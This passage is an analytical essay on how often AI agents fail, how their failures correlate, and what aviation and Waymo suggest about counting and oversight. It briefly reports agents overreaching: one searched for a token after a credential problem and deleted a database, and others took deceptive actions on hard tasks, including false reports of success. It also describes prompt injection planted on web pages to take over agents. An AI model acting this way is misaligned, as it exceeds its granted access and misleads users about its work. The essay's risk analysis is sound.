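To measure how often agents fail as tasks get longer, METR estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps that all had to succeed. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

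The account fitted fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard rate implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Human success declined much more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded at about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4%. People may recover better from their mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of very different ability.

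Ord changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate means k = 1, but Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, which implies that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than Ord had first thought, and worse on short ones.

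The two curves give very different answers for users who need high reliability. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Taking 12 hours as correct, the curves imply these limits:

| Success rate needed | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
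|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

Nobody should plan around the bottom rows, because they extend the curves far beyond what METR measured. Ord himself calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain."

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't show that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose the agent never fails on half the tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. Across all tasks, 25% fail in the first hour. Of those still running, 17% fail in the second hour and 10% in the third, because a growing share of them are easy.

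Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the runs suggested that it rises. But this could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it, and the analysis depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

Users can benefit from knowing which tasks an agent does reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Someone who has seen the agent succeed repeatedly at one kind of task therefore has reason to expect fewer failures there than its average failure rate suggests.

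Most failures in METR's tests wouldn't be costly. An agent that gives up has usually wasted only some time and computing power. One costly failure in 2,000 tasks is a 99.95% success rate, but METR doesn't publish even a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Hard tasks may still be linked to harm. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. The PocketOS agent searched for a token after it hit a credential problem. If users delegate longer and harder work, their agents will meet more obstacles like this.

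#### Better models

Rapid improvement is a serious objection to the claim that losses will outgrow benefits. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week by November 2026, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The trend is more certain than the task length at any one point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

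With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a horizon ten times longer is a tenth as likely to fail in each hour of work. Total failures would then rise only if people delegated more than ten times as much work. If costly failures became rarer at the same pace, the user with ten exposed databases would go from losing $30 a task to gaining $60 within a year.

But nobody has shown that costly failures fall at that pace. Users may also delegate longer tasks as the horizon grows. If the tasks and the horizon both become ten times as long, the chance of failure per task stays the same. If each task also puts more at risk, the expected loss per task goes up.

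Users can keep the worst losses from growing quickly as an agent gains autonomy. Most of its actions are reversible, and people can change its permissions after it oversteps, as some of Mittal and colleagues' participants did. An agent can also work unsupervised for a week in a copy of the system, where the worst outcome is a wasted week. The worst losses therefore grow quickly mainly when users widen an agent's access to live systems and stop checking its work at the same time.

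### Do agents fail together?

Suppose 100,000 users each have a 1-in-2,000 chance every day of losing $20,000. On average, 50 users lose a total of $1 million each day. If the failures are independent, the number who lose money is between about 36 and 64 on 95% of days. If all the failures share one cause, nobody loses money on 1,999 days out of 2,000, and on the remaining day everyone does, for a total of $2 billion.

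Each user's odds and the average total loss are the same in both cases. Correlation does extra harm only when losses are worse because they happen together. For example, Railway's team restored Crane's data within half an hour once he reached the chief executive, but a team that could handle 50 recoveries a day would need 2,000 days to complete 100,000 requested at once. An insurer that collected $1 million a day would need about five and a half years of premiums in reserve to pay $2 billion in claims at once.

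Even if only a tenth of each user's risk came from the shared cause, all users would still lose $20,000 on the same day about once in 55 years. If all of the risk came from that cause, this would happen about once in five and a half years.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Many machines needed manual repair, which took days because so many had crashed at once.

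#### Shared models

Using the same algorithm can leave people worse off even when nothing fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyzed firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. If two firms use the same ranking, the second to choose gets the ranking's second choice, whereas if they rank the applicants separately, it often gets its own first choice. Even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, so that each firm prefers it, the two hires together can be worse than if both firms had relied on their staff.

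Using different models gives less protection than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, different models' mistakes will become rarer but more alike as the models improve.

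In a simulated job market, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

These agreement rates overstate how often models fail together, because they leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 questions, including four that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to three of those four. They agree on 75% of their joint errors. But at least one model is wrong on 16 questions, and they share a wrong answer on only three of those, or 19%. A newer measure, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language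 Models* (2026), includes all 16 questions.

Other results suggest that the problem is smaller, or at least different. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if one missing piece of knowledge affected several answers. Across 24 models, Ali found little of this pattern beyond differences in overall skill. Within a single model, it appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Thousands of users may likewise share an agent's standing instructions, which are also a prompt, so a flaw in them could matter as much as a flaw in the model.

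Users who give the same model the same task will often get the same outcome. In METR's data, an agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao cites this result from Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Correlated errors also weaken automated review. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Using a reviewer from another company may only partly solve this problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions.

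#### A weakness and a trigger

All this evidence concerns answers to questions, and a wrong answer to a science question is very different from a deleted database. Two agents can also share a weakness without failing at the same time. Every Railway customer with a similar token was exposed to the same accident as Crane, but it could happen to them only if their own agent went looking for a token. For everyone to fail at once, something such as a bad update or an attack has to trigger the weakness everywhere.

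An attacker could provide the trigger by planting instructions on a page that many agents read. If 10,000 agents read the page and the success rates from Trajectory Labs' tests held, the attacker would take over about nine of them if they all ran Anthropic's latest models, or about 1,900 if they all ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shared suppliers spread repairs as well as failures. When Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours, it protected its other customers as well as Crane. If those customers had been divided among 50 small hosts, each host might not have made the same change until it had lost a customer's database. Concentrating customers with fewer suppliers therefore probably makes small failures rarer, because a supplier learns from each one, but makes the largest possible failure bigger.

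### Can people correct their behavior in time?

A shared cause can also remove the early failures that would warn users. With 100,000 users and independent failures, about 50 people lose their data on the first day, and anyone who collects the reports can estimate the failure rate within a week. If all the failures have a single cause, there is a 58% chance that none happens in the first three years (0.9995^1,095), which would look to users like evidence for relaxing their rules.

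Models also change faster than any one user can test them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, someone who delegates ten tasks a week would delegate about 110. Even if all of them went well, that is far fewer than the roughly 1,700 clean tasks the user in the running example would need.

A vendor, like an insurer, can pool many customers' records. It could learn the failure rate before the next model arrived if it could recognize the failures or its customers reported them.

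Near misses and tests can also give a warning without a large loss. METR found that agents overreach on hard tasks without needing a catastrophe to show it. Replit and Railway each changed their products within days of a single accident.

So people can correct course even when failures are rare, unless nobody collects the small failures or a failure stays hidden, as the Medicare breach did from the agency it affected. Deceptive actions are particularly bad because a user who reads a false report of success will record the task as another success.

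### What users would choose together

Suppose the 100,000 users can choose between a popular supplier and a set of small ones. The popular supplier's agent is worth $20 more a day to each user. The chance of a failure is 1 in 2,000 a day with either choice, but the popular supplier's agents all fail at once, and its customers then wait for the same recovery team. Each customer loses an extra $1 for every customer waiting.

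With 20,000 customers, the wait would cost each of them $20,000 after a failure, or $10 a day on average. Even after subtracting that, the popular supplier is worth $10 a day more than the small ones, so more people join. People stop joining at 40,000 customers, when the expected cost of waiting reaches $20 a day and cancels the advantage.

| Customers of the popular supplier | Total extra benefit a day | Total expected cost of waiting a day | Net gain a day |
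|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 20,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 40,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

When the users decide separately, they gain nothing from the popular supplier's better agent, because each new customer considers their own wait but ignores how much longer everyone else will wait. Nobody has misjudged the odds or harmed an outsider. If the users decided together, only 20,000 of them would use that supplier, and they could share the $200,000 a day.

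This shows that the conclusion can be true, but not that the shortfall is large. If delegation is otherwise worth $25 a day to each of the 100,000 users, they end up with $2.5 million a day when they could have had $2.7 million, about 7% less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports a similarly reassuring result for a related problem. The price of anarchy compares the best possible total outcome with the one people reach when each acts in their own interest. In the paper's model of a hiring market, monoculture didn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The model doesn't include recovery teams that can be overwhelmed or firms that can go bankrupt, so the result doesn't carry over directly to agents that delete data.

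Reasonable individual choices seem most likely to add up to too much risk when agents have wide access to live systems, depend on the same few suppliers and can take irreversible actions. Users of these agents leave out of their calculations a loss that could be very large, and they may see no failures before it happens. The choices don't seem to add up to too much risk when agents write code in isolated copies with tested backups, because even a fault that struck every user would mostly just waste their time. Most current use is probably closer to the second case, but users move towards the first whenever they connect an agent to customer records, email or payments.

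### Aviation's example

Air travel shows that a dangerous activity can grow while total harm falls. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying had fallen 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, but risk fell faster, so fewer people died.

Early airliners also shared designs and suppliers, and their worst accidents were far too rare for a passenger to learn from experience. Flying did not become intolerably dangerous, although anyone applying the five-step argument in 1970 could have made a good case that it would. It stayed tolerable because aviation had institutions that learned on everyone's behalf. Independent investigators examined crashes and published the causes, crews could report near misses in confidence, and regulators made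 every airline fix a fault that one airline had discovered.

Those institutions didn't prevent every shared failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet, which they could do because they had the authority and knew which aircraft had the software.

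Aviation also benefited from slower change. An airliner's design stays in service for decades, so lessons from one crash apply to thousands of later flights. A lesson about one AI model may be out of date in a few months, although a lesson about tokens or backups will last longer.

### Waymo's count

Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer comparison because they are also AI systems that act without a person approving each move. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (reported in TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

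On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November, and in a separate incident another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones after freeway rides resumed in late July.

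The department therefore acted on near misses even though the overall crash figures were good. An average over 270 million miles can hide a specific situation that the cars handle badly. Similarly, an agent's high success rate across all tasks is weak evidence of how it behaves when a login fails.

The ban was also narrow. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, but it had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so the company and its passengers kept most of the benefit while Waymo worked on the part that had failed.

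California could do this because it controls permits and collects records. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced a yearly report on test miles and the times when a safety driver took over. Companies with testing permits logged more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025. The state can also stop a single company. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

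Even a careful count has limits. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. Deaths are also too rare to support firm conclusions. American roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

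#### Who counts for agents

No public body appears to keep a comparable count for general-purpose agents. Several organizations hold part of it:

- Vendors can count tasks and actions, but they often can't tell whether a deleted file mattered.
- Users know what they lost, but they have little reason to report it and may not notice at all.
- METR counts successes and failures on test tasks, where there is no customer to harm.
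- Public incident databases collect failures, mostly from the news, and don't know how many tasks went well.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to critical infrastructure. A car rental firm's missing bookings probably wouldn't qualify, and a list of serious incidents wouldn't show the rate at which they occur.

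Part of the difficulty is that agent use has no obvious unit comparable to a mile driven. Tasks range from a one-line correction to a week of work, and actions range from reading a file to paying an invoice. Car crashes are also easier to count than agent failures because they happen in public and usually leave visible damage.

Counting particular actions would be more practical. Vendors and hosting companies could report how many times agents deleted live data, sent messages outside the firm or made payments, and how many of those actions nobody had asked for. An independent body could check a sample against the users' own accounts and publish the results for each model. If unrequested deletions rose after a new release, a regulator with the right powers, or a host acting alone, could require a person to confirm every deletion until the vendor fixed the problem. Agents could keep writing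 code in the meantime, as Waymo's cars kept driving in the city.
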